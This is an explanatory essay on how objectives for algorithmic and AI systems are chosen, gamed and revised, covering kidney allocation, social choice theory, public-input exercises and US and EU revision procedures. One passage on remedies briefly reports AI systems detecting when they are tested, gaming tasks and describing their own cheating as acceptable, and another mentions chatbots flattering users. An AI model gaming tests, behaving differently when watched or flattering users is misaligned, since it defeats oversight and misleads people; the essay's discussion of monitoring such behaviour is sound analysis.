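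About 1 in 45 of all transplanted organs were placed out of order in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026). For kidneys alone, the 2024 share was 22.6%, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026).

Yu and colleagues focused on 4,313 donors for whom organizations followed the list when allocating one kidney but not the other. The table shows when organizations stopped following the list for the second kidney.

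| Year | Kidneys out of order | Median position on the list | Median number of hospitals already asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

Organizations became quicker to abandon the list, but the change appears smaller when measured by the number of hospitals they asked than by list positions, which fell from 393 to 28. Most of that fall came between 2020 and 2021, when the number of hospitals barely changed. New geographic rules took effect in 2021, replacing local boundaries with a circle around the donor's hospital. This probably put patients from more hospitals near the top of each list, so that 66 positions covered about as many hospitals as 393 had before.

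### Rival explanations

In a statement on the New York Times coverage, AOPO, the organizations' trade association, describes skipping patients on the list as an emergency route for organs that might otherwise go to waste. Its *U.S. Organ Procurement Organizations Achieve Record Organs Recovered and Transplanted in 2024* argues that CMS pushes the organizations to recover more organs while other policies discourage hospitals from accepting them. In 2024, 9,266 recovered kidneys went unused, an 83% increase in five years.

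If poor organ quality were the reason, it should usually affect both of a donor's kidneys. But in the pairs Yu and colleagues studied, the first kidney was placed at a median position of 9, and the usual quality score for the second kidneys was about the same in 2024 as in 2020. This is good evidence against the organizations' explanation, but it covers only 37% of the kidneys placed out of order in 2024. In just over half the cases, both kidneys went out of order, and their quality scores worsened over the period.

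One kidney can also be harder to place than the other, and the national data don't record damage or unusual anatomy in individual kidneys. Surgeons often prefer left kidneys because their veins are longer, and 58% of the second kidneys were right kidneys, so anatomy may explain some of the difference.

Another explanation is that the 2021 rules made following the list slower. If organizations were trying to save time, the hospital that took the first kidney would be an obvious place to offer the second, but only 15% of second kidneys went there in 2024. Second kidneys also spent longer on ice, a median of 24 hours compared with 19. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital might not want to accept two risky kidneys from the same donor.

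The timing doesn't clearly favor any explanation. He and colleagues date the increase to 2019, before either the CMS metrics or the geographic rules took effect. President Trump ordered new metrics in July 2019, so organizations may have begun preparing for them. In *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026) found that hospitals were already passing over their own higher-ranked patients in records from 2015 to 2018.

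In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu 2026), Miko Yu says the reasons are hard to tease out and that each organization may have its own threshold. Her coauthor Joel Adler thinks workarounds are almost inevitable when outside pressures don't match shared goals. Yu and colleagues did not check whether organizations close to losing their territories skip more patients than those with secure rankings, which would be a stronger test of the metrics' effect. The evidence so far is consistent with gaming, but it doesn't show how many of these placements were gaming and how many were rescues.

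### What each remedy costs and misses

A regulator can add a metric for whatever the first one leaves out. Suppose an organization recovers 100 kidneys. It can place 70 by following the list, or 73 if it skips the list for 15 of them. If each transplant earns one point and each skip costs *λ* points, skipping pays only when:

73 − 15λ > 70, or λ < 0.2

The regulator therefore has to decide how many skips are acceptable to save one kidney. In this example, the break-even point is five. If the penalty is too high, kidneys go to waste, and if it is too low, the gaming continues. Organizations may also find ways to game the new metric.

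Hidden or random tests are harder to prepare for. An agency can publish the standard and keep the test cases secret, but it must keep paying for new cases, and companies can't be sure in advance that they will pass. Secrecy also fails if a system can tell that it is being tested, which Fable 5.2's results suggest may be possible.

Field monitoring avoids this problem by observing ordinary use. If 2% of an AI system's sessions involve serious gaming, an inspector needs about 150 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, or about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%. Someone must then recognize the gaming, which may require expert knowledge and access to private conversations. Asking the system is not enough, since models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

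The US health department has tried a form of field monitoring for organ placements. In August 2025, it launched a public dashboard of out-of-order placements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The share of placements made out of order had already fallen from 19% in 2024 to 15.2% in June, so the dashboard can't explain the whole decline. Federal officials and journalists had been scrutinizing the practice before then.

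He and colleagues found that the share of skipping for kidneys fell from 20.2% to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, while the share of recovered kidneys that reached a recipient rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. Less skipping didn't lead to more waste overall, although a change in how the network scores kidney quality may have affected both figures.

Monitoring also depends on honest record-keeping. By 2024, "other" had become the most common recorded reason for refusing the second kidneys in Yu and colleagues' pairs. Some out-of-order placements may not appear as such because of how hospitals must record their refusals.

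An outcome audit checks whether people ended up better off. This is closest to the purpose, but it can take years and can miss people who never received the service. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between recipients of the first and second kidneys, so an audit of recipients alone would find nothing wrong. But recipients of the second kidneys were more likely to have private insurance, and those on dialysis had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for recipients of the first. An auditor would also have to follow the patients who were passed over to measure the harm to them. Gupta and colleagues followed patients whom hospitals had skipped and found that they waited an average of 1.64 years for a first offer, compared with 1.37 years for other patients.

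## What makes the choice of an objective democratic

Monitoring and audits can show whether a system serves the purpose behind its objective, but not whether the public had any say in that purpose. When people ask for a more democratic choice, they may want any of four things:

- **Authorization.** Elected officials, or people who answer to them, choose the objective and can change it.
- **Participation.** People whom the system affects can influence the choice.
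- **Fair aggregation.** When people disagree, a fair rule combines their views.
- **Public justification.** Whoever makes the choice gives reasons that citizens with different values could accept.

Companies sometimes describe wider access as democratic, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) does when it refers to "democratized access to AI". But people can use a system every day without having any say in its objective.

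A choice can meet one of the four standards and fail another. The organ network's board had the authority to change the lung score, but it invited public comments only after changing it. Homeless clients in Allegheny County took part in focus groups, but those groups didn't cover the current weights. A referendum counts every vote equally, but voters can put an unpopular group last without giving a reason. Germany's ethics commission gave public reasons for its position on crash victims, but nobody had elected its members.

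Only authorization gives citizens a way to remove people who choose badly, so the other three can't replace it. But voters rarely pick a candidate because of one objective function, so authorization alone gives them little control over it.

### The case for public control

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues for public control in four steps:

1. An AI system maximizes a single measurable objective.
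2. People want different things, so almost any objective creates winners and losers.
3. To judge the overall result, someone must decide how much each person's gain or loss counts.
4. The public should make that decision through debate and binding collective choices.

The third step has a simple formula:

change in social welfare = ω₁ΔV₁ + ω₂ΔV₂ + … + ωₙΔVₙ

Each *ΔV* is what one person gains or loses, and each *ω* is how much that person's welfare counts. Suppose new software at a benefits office saves 900 claimants $10 each but costs 100 poorer claimants $80 each. The gains are $9,000 and the losses $8,000, so the software is an improvement if every dollar counts equally. If a dollar counts twice as much for the poorer claimants, their losses count as $16,000, and the software makes things worse.

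Kasy also suggests using the formula in reverse, to infer the weights from a decision. An office that adopts this software is treating a dollar for a poorer claimant as worth at most about $1.13 for anyone else. He thinks these weights can measure whose interests have power. But the inference works only if the office knew about the losses, and it may not have checked.

Kasy doesn't expect companies to choose these weights well on their own. If they mainly maximize profit, they will honor their ethical commitments only to the extent that these are compatible with profit, unless workers, journalists, courts or legislators pressure them. He also considers self-determination a goal in itself. His argument depends on this, because even if someone has to weigh gains against losses, it doesn't follow that the public would do so better than judges or experts.

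Another argument starts from John Rawls's view that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about how to live. Even if a company discovered the correct moral theory, it couldn't convince everyone, and building that theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it. On this view, society needs a fair way to choose principles more than it needs the true ones.

Rawls's work suggests two ways to find an objective people can agree on. One is to look for principles that people accept for different reasons, such as basic human rights. These are more useful for setting side constraints than weights, since agreement that nobody should starve doesn't settle how long a benefits claim should take. The other is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a claimant with missing records would probably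 want the benefits office to check carefully. But this agreement is hypothetical, and people who try the exercise can reach different answers. Voting and public debate have the advantage that real people endorse the result.

### The case against more participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people, more deeply, in more decisions about AI. He has five objections:

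- AI does not create a need for legitimacy that broad participation would meet.
- Participation overlaps with institutions that already govern AI.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is "morally myopic", so it creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate people to ask for it.

One objection to choosing objectives democratically is that it takes too many resources. If a city used 50 AI systems and asked 100 residents to spend two days on each, it would need 10,000 days of residents' time. Retired people and those with flexible jobs could give that time more easily than single parents with two jobs. The city could pay people to attend, but then it would have less money for services.

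The claim about overlap is more accurate about what existing institutions could do than about what they have done. Congress could have set weights for housing or kidneys but did not, and legislators have left most choices about commercial chatbots to developers.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to companies. This is compatible with much of Kasy's argument, though Kasy also wants control at many levels of society, especially by the people affected. For the benefits office, a sensible compromise would have legislators vote on the main weights and a paid panel of claimants review the results every few years.

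Other writers reject more of the skeptics' case. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight skeptical arguments as plausible at first glance but mistaken. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, accepts some of Himmelreich's criticism but blames how these exercises are run. It argues that organizers should do more to ensure participants understand the subject, and that existing efforts add public input to a system whose basic design nobody questions.

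### When the system shapes what people want

A system can also influence the preferences it is supposed to follow. If a chatbot flatters its users, they may come to expect flattery and vote for more of it.

In the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Aziz Huq and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar accept that AI systems shape preferences but deny that this makes democratic control impossible. They argue that governments, markets and other people have always influenced what citizens want, so there was never a pure set of preferences for AI to corrupt. They add that people who see false stories in a news feed can still look for other sources.

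Huq and Cuéllar worry more that AI can hide policy choices. One of their examples is MiDAS, software that Michigan used in its unemployment benefits system. State officials made policy when they set the threshold for denying benefits and decided how to staff the agency that reconsidered denials. Huq and Cuéllar think this policy may have been harder to challenge because it was "buried in the cost function of the algorithm", where even frontline staff would not see it.

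Their argument shows that democratic control is possible, but not that any particular vote is fair. A small influence can decide a close vote. If a proposal would lose by 48% to 52%, a company could make it win by 51% to 49% by changing the minds of three voters in every hundred. They also wrote before chatbots were widespread, and a persuasive chatbot may be harder to resist than a news feed. Officials can reduce the problem by asking people what they want before a system is released and by including people who don't use it.

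### Majorities that go in circles

Even if people's preferences are entirely their own, a majority vote may not produce a stable choice. Suppose the legislature must decide which aim the benefits office should put first: speed, accuracy or equity, meaning similar results for different kinds of claimants. Three equally large groups of legislators rank them as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
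|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed | Accuracy | Equity |
| B | Accuracy | Equity | Speed |
| C | Equity | Speed | Accuracy |

Groups A and C prefer speed to accuracy, groups A and B prefer accuracy to equity, and groups B and C prefer equity to speed. Whichever objective the legislature chooses, two thirds of its members prefer one of the other two. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

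Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. As long as everyone votes for what they prefer in each round, the aim that enters last wins. If the first vote is between speed and accuracy, speed wins and then loses to equity. Starting with accuracy and equity instead makes speed the final winner, because accuracy beats equity and then loses to speed.

Legislators who plan ahead can change the outcome, but it still depends on the order of the votes. In the first of these agendas, group A can foresee that speed will lose to equity, which is group A's last choice. If group A votes for accuracy in the first round instead, accuracy will win that round and then beat equity.

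Other voting rules don't fully solve the problem. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second would produce a three-way tie here. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
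- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Cycles among three options are not especially common. If many voters ranked the options at random, the chance of a cycle would be about 9%, and real preferences tend to be more orderly. Cycles are harder to avoid when voters choose weights, because there are so many ways to divide them.

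### Why thresholds are easier than weights

If the legislature only has to choose one number, such as a deadline for deciding claims, majority rule usually works. Suppose five legislators want deadlines of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 90 days, and each likes a deadline less the further it is from their ideal. The median, 30 days, beats every alternative. The legislators who want 30, 45 and 90 days would vote for it over any shorter deadline, and those who want 10, 20 and 30 would vote for it over any longer one.

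The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the legislator who wants 90 days asked for 200, the average would rise from 39 days to 61, but the median would stay at 30. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests median-based methods for setting the thresholds that an AI system must meet before anyone may use it.

The condition for this result is that each legislator has a single ideal from which support steadily falls. A legislator who would accept either an instant decision or a careful 60-day review, but nothing in between, doesn't meet it. If enough legislators have such preferences, cycles can return.

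A set of weights usually has no equivalent of the median. Suppose group A wants to give 60% of the weight to speed, group B to accuracy, and group C to equity, and each would give 20% to each of the other two aims. The table shows how far several proposals are from each group's ideal, adding up the differences in percentage points. A group prefers a proposal with a smaller total.

| Speed / accuracy / equity | Group A | Group B | Group C |
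|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 / 45 / 35 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 35 / 20 / 45 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Each row beats the row above it by two groups to one. The third row beats the last, so the legislature could keep replacing one set of weights with another forever, even though everyone's preferences are simple and consistent.

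Taking the median of each weight separately doesn't help. The three medians are 20% each, which add up to only 60%. Scaling them to total 100% gives the equal split in the first row, which a majority would vote to replace.

Legislators could instead settle one weight at a time. If they start with equity, its median weight is 20%. Group C considers speed and accuracy equally important, so if it votes that way, speed and accuracy get 40% each. But if legislators start with speed, speed gets 20% and the other two get 40% each. The aim they consider first gets the smallest weight, which again gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

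Averaging everyone's preferred weights always produces an answer, but it rewards exaggeration. If group A pretended to care only about speed, the average weight on speed would rise from 33% to 47%.

The problem largely disappears with only two aims, because choosing one weight determines the other. A legislature can also debate outcomes instead of weights, as the kidney committee did, but majorities may cycle over outcomes too.

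### Protecting minorities from the majority

A stable majority can also be unfair. If 70% of residents want speed and 30% need careful checks because their records are complicated, the 30% could lose ten majority votes in a row.

Legislators can protect the smaller group with a side constraint, such as a maximum rate of wrongful denials for any group of claimants. They can also require a larger majority. In the three-group example, each winning coalition has exactly two thirds of the votes, so requiring more than two thirds would end the cycle by blocking every change. That would help whoever benefits from the current weights, but it would hurt a minority that already does poorly under them.

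Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportionality, which means that a group with 30% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions. In the ten votes above, the smaller group should get its way about three times. This works for a series of separate decisions, such as which features to improve each year, but less well for a single decision. Someone also has to decide which votes count as equally important.

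A Pareto-efficient choice can be very unfair. If a result is perfect for one person and terrible for everyone else, it may be impossible to help the others without making that person worse off.

Equal votes may be unfair if an objective affects some people much more than others. Bachmann and colleagues therefore doubt that everyone's preferences should always count equally. They suggest that people should decide such questions democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but someone would then have to choose the council.

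### Public choices at each stage of development

Bachmann and colleagues use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to propose public decisions throughout the development of an AI system.

| Stage | Possible public decision |
|---|---|
| Permission to build | Elect a small set of measures that the system must satisfy, and set each threshold by a median |
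| Training data | Vote on the mix of different types of data and on types to exclude |
| Labels | Combine conflicting labels with a suitable voting rule, or keep the disagreement in the data |
| Model design and training objective | Vote among workable options, or let groups veto the ones they find worst |
| Fine-tuning | Choose a set of written principles that represents different groups |
| Daily use | Apply principles and a mix of information sources that people chose in advance |

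The proposal for labels shows how a technical choice can change what a model learns. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment abusive. Developers often record only the majority's answer, so the model learns that the comment is abusive. If they instead record that 60% of raters called it abusive, the model learns that people disagree.

Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests of whether public input has the right effect. For example, nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. A developer can produce one answer using the public's input and another without it, and check which one people prefer. If they prefer the answer produced without their input, the method of combining their views has failed.

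The training objective gets less attention than it deserves. Bachmann and colleagues recognize that it can involve trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, but they group it with decisions about model design. They treat both as a vote among several options, and such a vote can cycle. They also suggest limiting the options to those that can do the job, which would give agenda power to the engineers who draw up the list. They acknowledge that developers can use technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion.

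Their work is theoretical. They don't test the proposals on real people or specify who the stakeholders are, and they know of no existing method for choosing measures and thresholds at the same time.

### An AI trained to win votes

One practical trial of public input is *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which used votes as the objective. People recruited in the UK and the US played an online investment game for real money. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received equal amounts, between two and ten coins each. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

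The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. They then trained an AI system to find the division rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for the last rounds. To discourage strategic voting, the researchers made each rule's chance of selection equal to its share of the group's votes.

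| Rival rule | Share who voted for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Divide the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Pay players in proportion to the coins they contributed | 60.8% |
| Pay players according to what share of their own coins they contributed | 54.5% |
| Use a rule from an AI trained on simulated players who only maximized their earnings | 57.2% |
| Let trained human players divide the fund | 63.3% |

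The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for contributing a large share of what they had, so poorer players could do well. It paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it did not reliably beat the similar rule in the third row.

This experiment also shows that a minority can protect itself when it can withhold something the majority needs. The AI trained on purely self-interested players favored the three poorer players so heavily that the richest one soon stopped contributing, and everyone did worse. Disabled claimants at a benefits office usually have nothing to withhold, so a system that maximized votes could neglect them without losing anything. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as laws often do.

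The players chose only the rule for their last few rounds. The researchers designed the game and selected the rival rules. They stress that they are not proposing to let AI systems make policy without human intervention.

### Writing principles for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. The exercise was called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted online on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

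Software sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted. The researchers then looked for statements that both groups supported, using a score that multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. If 90% of that group and 20% of the other approve of a statement, it has 76% support overall but a score of only 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group approves of has less support overall, at 70%, but a higher score of 0.49.

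This method gives a minority some protection, but only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own group. People with a rare disability might be spread across both groups. The method also tends to remove the statements on which people disagree most, and choosing weights requires settling those conflicts.

About half of the ideas in the public's principles matched Anthropic's own. The public's principles emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles and found that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and math. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

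Anthropic's researchers decided which statements to remove or combine and how to turn the rest into principles for training. The company also decided what to do with the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, about the needs of people with disabilities, to those it used for Claude 3. Bachmann and colleagues criticize the process for offering no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views.

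### OpenAI's public surveys

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, the company reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes in the spec, but that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, a larger report that followed in August 2025, describes recruiting about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking.

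OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, and the 80% figure is a rough measure of support for it because the model had already learned from human preferences and had to interpret vague instructions.

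Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It postponed allowing erotica for adults, another popular request, until it had done more research and product work.

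The refusal on political targeting may well have been right, because participants judged individual answers and had no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. But the refusal also shows that the survey was advisory. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants and that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

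In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of what participants had told them. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 requests. Participants had rated these criteria from −10 to 10, and had written many of them. The researchers calculated how much each criterion should count in a model's score:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

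If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 10. If one person writes a criterion that nobody else sees and rates it 10, its weight is also 10. This formula gives unusual views more influence than adding up the ratings would. The researchers chose this formula and say it may not be the best one.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the list, with up to four compatible criteria per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full list is to include relevant Islamic context, and another is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. Neither appears in the short version. They warn that the short version often reflects the biases of dominant views among the participants.

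In a test of the criteria, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they predict a group's preferences better than an individual member's.

The project produced a public dataset that outsiders can use to compare models with participants' views, but it did not produce a binding change to the Model Spec. OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a group from across the company approves the final version. Survey participants cannot vote on the final version or replace the people who approve it.

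## Who can revise an objective after deployment

An AI system can keep changing even after a public body has carefully chosen its objective. OpenAI can amend its Model Spec without another survey, and a vendor can replace the model behind a benefits office's software without changing any public document.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a benefits office's software estimates the chance that each claimant is eligible and approves everyone above 80%. One claimant gets 85% and receives the benefit. A year later, any of four changes could cause the office to refuse someone in the same situation:

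- **The written objective changes.** The office tells the vendor to predict fraud instead of eligibility, and the claimant's incomplete records look suspicious.
- **A weight or threshold changes.** The office raises the threshold to 90%.
- **The model changes.** The vendor retrains the software on newer claims, and the new version gives the claimant 75%.
- **The world changes.** A hospital starts recording diagnoses in a new format, which the software misreads, so its estimate drops to 75%.

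Changes in the world can affect how a deployed system performs, which engineers call drift. Drift isn't a revision, because nobody at the office or the vendor decided on it, and the office can find it only by monitoring results. For example, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may do badly on claims involving long COVID (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

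A claimant who is refused can't tell whether the objective, the threshold or the model changed. A new objective or threshold will often appear in a policy document, but there may be no public record that a model was retrained.

The table shows who can make each kind of revision to a system that an American government body uses. The speeds are rough.

| Who | Objective | Weights or thresholds | Model | Usual speed | Public notice |
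|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Yes, by statute | Yes, but rarely does | Can ban one or require tests | Months to years | Public bill and vote |
| Agency | Within the statute | Within the statute | If it owns the model or the contract allows it | Years for a formal rule, weeks for a contract term | Draft and comments for most binding rules, often nothing for a model update |
| President | Can direct federal agencies | Can direct federal agencies | Can order agencies to stop using one | Days to sign an order, longer to carry it out | Usually a published order, with no comment period |
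| Court | Can strike one down | Can strike them down | Can block its use | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Usually a public opinion |
| Deployer | If no law fixes it | Often, through settings | Can switch vendors | Hours to months | Usually none |
| Vendor | If the contract leaves it open | If the contract leaves them open | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Hours to weeks | Whatever the contract requires |

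The slowest ways to revise an objective tend to give the most notice. Caputo cites the Environmental Protection Agency's revision of its limit on fine particles in the air. To change that one number, the agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction. A vendor could make a larger change to a model's behavior in an afternoon, and the people it affects might never find out.

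### When an update needs new procedure

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". If each high-impact system had four updates a year, agencies would have to process nearly 1,800, far too many for three-year proceedings. Caputo therefore proposes that only a "material" change to a model should require new procedure. Four factors would guide that judgment:

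- **Outcomes.** The update moves a result, such as the approval rate for disability benefits, by more than a threshold the agency set in advance.
- **Reasoning.** The model starts relying on different factors, such as medical evidence instead of work history, so claimants need to present their cases differently.
- **Populations.** The update affects some groups differently, even if average accuracy improves.
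- **Architecture.** The agency moves to a different type of model instead of retraining the old one.

After a material change, the agency would notify the public, explain the expected effects and update a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would record the system's purpose and performance, all changes to date, who can authorize changes and what a vendor refuses to disclose. If the agency had kept the dossier and passed an independent audit, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

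The test for outcomes needs to compare individual decisions, because a revision can change them without changing the overall approval rate. Suppose the old and new versions of the benefits software each approve 60,000 of 100,000 claims, but the new version refuses 4,000 people whom the old one would have approved and approves 4,000 others. In that case, 8,000 people would get a different decision. An agency can detect this by running both versions on the same past claims and counting the decisions that differ.

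Small updates can also add up. If the threshold is two percentage points and five updates each lower the approval rate by 1.5 points, the rate falls by 7.5 points without any update crossing the threshold. To prevent this, the agency could compare each version with the last one it announced rather than the previous one.

Caputo's proposal is less clear about how much procedure a material change requires. He describes notice and an explanation as less onerous than full notice and comment. But he also argues that an update that changes the standard an agency applies effectively amends its rule, so it should go through the ordinary procedure for amending rules, which is usually notice and comment. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts can't demand more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act does, so a requirement of only notice and an explanation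 would probably need a new statute or a commitment by the agencies themselves.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets public benefits, must assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

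Some changes that are material under Caputo's population test might not count under this one. Allegheny County's 2025 update to its housing score, which lowered the share of women among top-scoring single applicants, looks material under Caputo's test. But the score's purpose was still to rank people for housing, and a European provider could argue that a similar change had not affected compliance.

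The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed, because a company can make a chatbot much more flattering with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

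The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a third approach for medical devices, approving changes before companies make them. Congress authorized this in 2022. A company that applies to sell an AI device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

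A benefits agency could borrow this idea by publishing a plan that lets the vendor retrain the model every three months, as long as wrongful denials don't rise for any group and no more than 1% of past claims get a different result. Changing the threshold would still require a public decision. Such a plan would work less well for benefits than for medicine, because a biopsy can often show whether a device was right about a tumor, while officials may disagree about who should have received a benefit. The plan also can't cover changes that nobody foresaw.

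### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has sometimes tried to keep an agency's aims stable by protecting its leaders from dismissal. Since 1935, the Supreme Court had allowed laws that let a president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court stopped allowing such laws on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding 6–3 that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it.

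The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. One is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the wholesale markets where grid operators decide which power plants run. Previously, a president who wanted those markets to give reliability more weight relative to cost could try to persuade the commissioners or wait for their terms to end, but now the president can probably replace them sooner by firing them.

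For most of the federal systems described so far, the decision changes little. The president could already fire the officials who run Medicare, federal housing programs and vehicle safety at will. This is partly why the housing department could drop its priorities for homeless people so quickly.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". The Federal Reserve shows why legislators might want to insulate an objective. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but didn't specify how to weight them. Economists usually defend its independence by arguing that politicians would be tempted to put too much weight on employment before an election, even though inflation would follow. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only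 agencies that influence monetary policy should get this protection. A commission that set the objective for a national credit-scoring system could face similar temptations.

Removal at will makes it clearer whom voters should blame, because it concentrates responsibility in the president. Caputo accepts this and agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to understand, but he objects that the Court's decision weakens expert agencies just as AI makes expertise more necessary. Of the four standards for a democratic choice, the decision strengthens authorization but does not improve participation or public justification.

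Congress can still slow down changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules, such as the duty to take public comments. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote. The president's party has only a bare majority on most commissions, so a change that required four votes out of five would need support from at least one member of the other party.

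That protection may be weaker than it looks, because a president can now remove the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. If the rule still requires four votes and only three commissioners remain, the commission can't change the objective, even to fix mistakes. Congress could take back some of the power it gave to commissions, but Justice Neil Gorsuch expects a president would veto such a law, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses.

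### Correcting the kidney waiting list

Most revisions apply only to future decisions, but when the organ network removed a race-based formula, it also corrected the effects of past decisions.

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from a blood test, age and sex. Patients who are not on dialysis start to earn waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. A widely used version of the equation multiplied the result by about 1.16 for patients recorded as Black, which made their kidneys look healthier. When it gave a Black patient an estimate of 20, it gave a non-Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex about 17 (20 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 17.2). The equation therefore made the threshold stricter for Black patients, even though the written rule was the same for everyone.

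The network banned race-based equations in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral equation and to request the missing waiting time for them. A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction. The corrections added 51,061 years of waiting time in total, with a median of 1.7 years and a mean of about 2.4 years.

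After the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. It then declined by 0.10 per month, but the rate for other candidates declined equally fast, so the correction probably wasn't wearing off.

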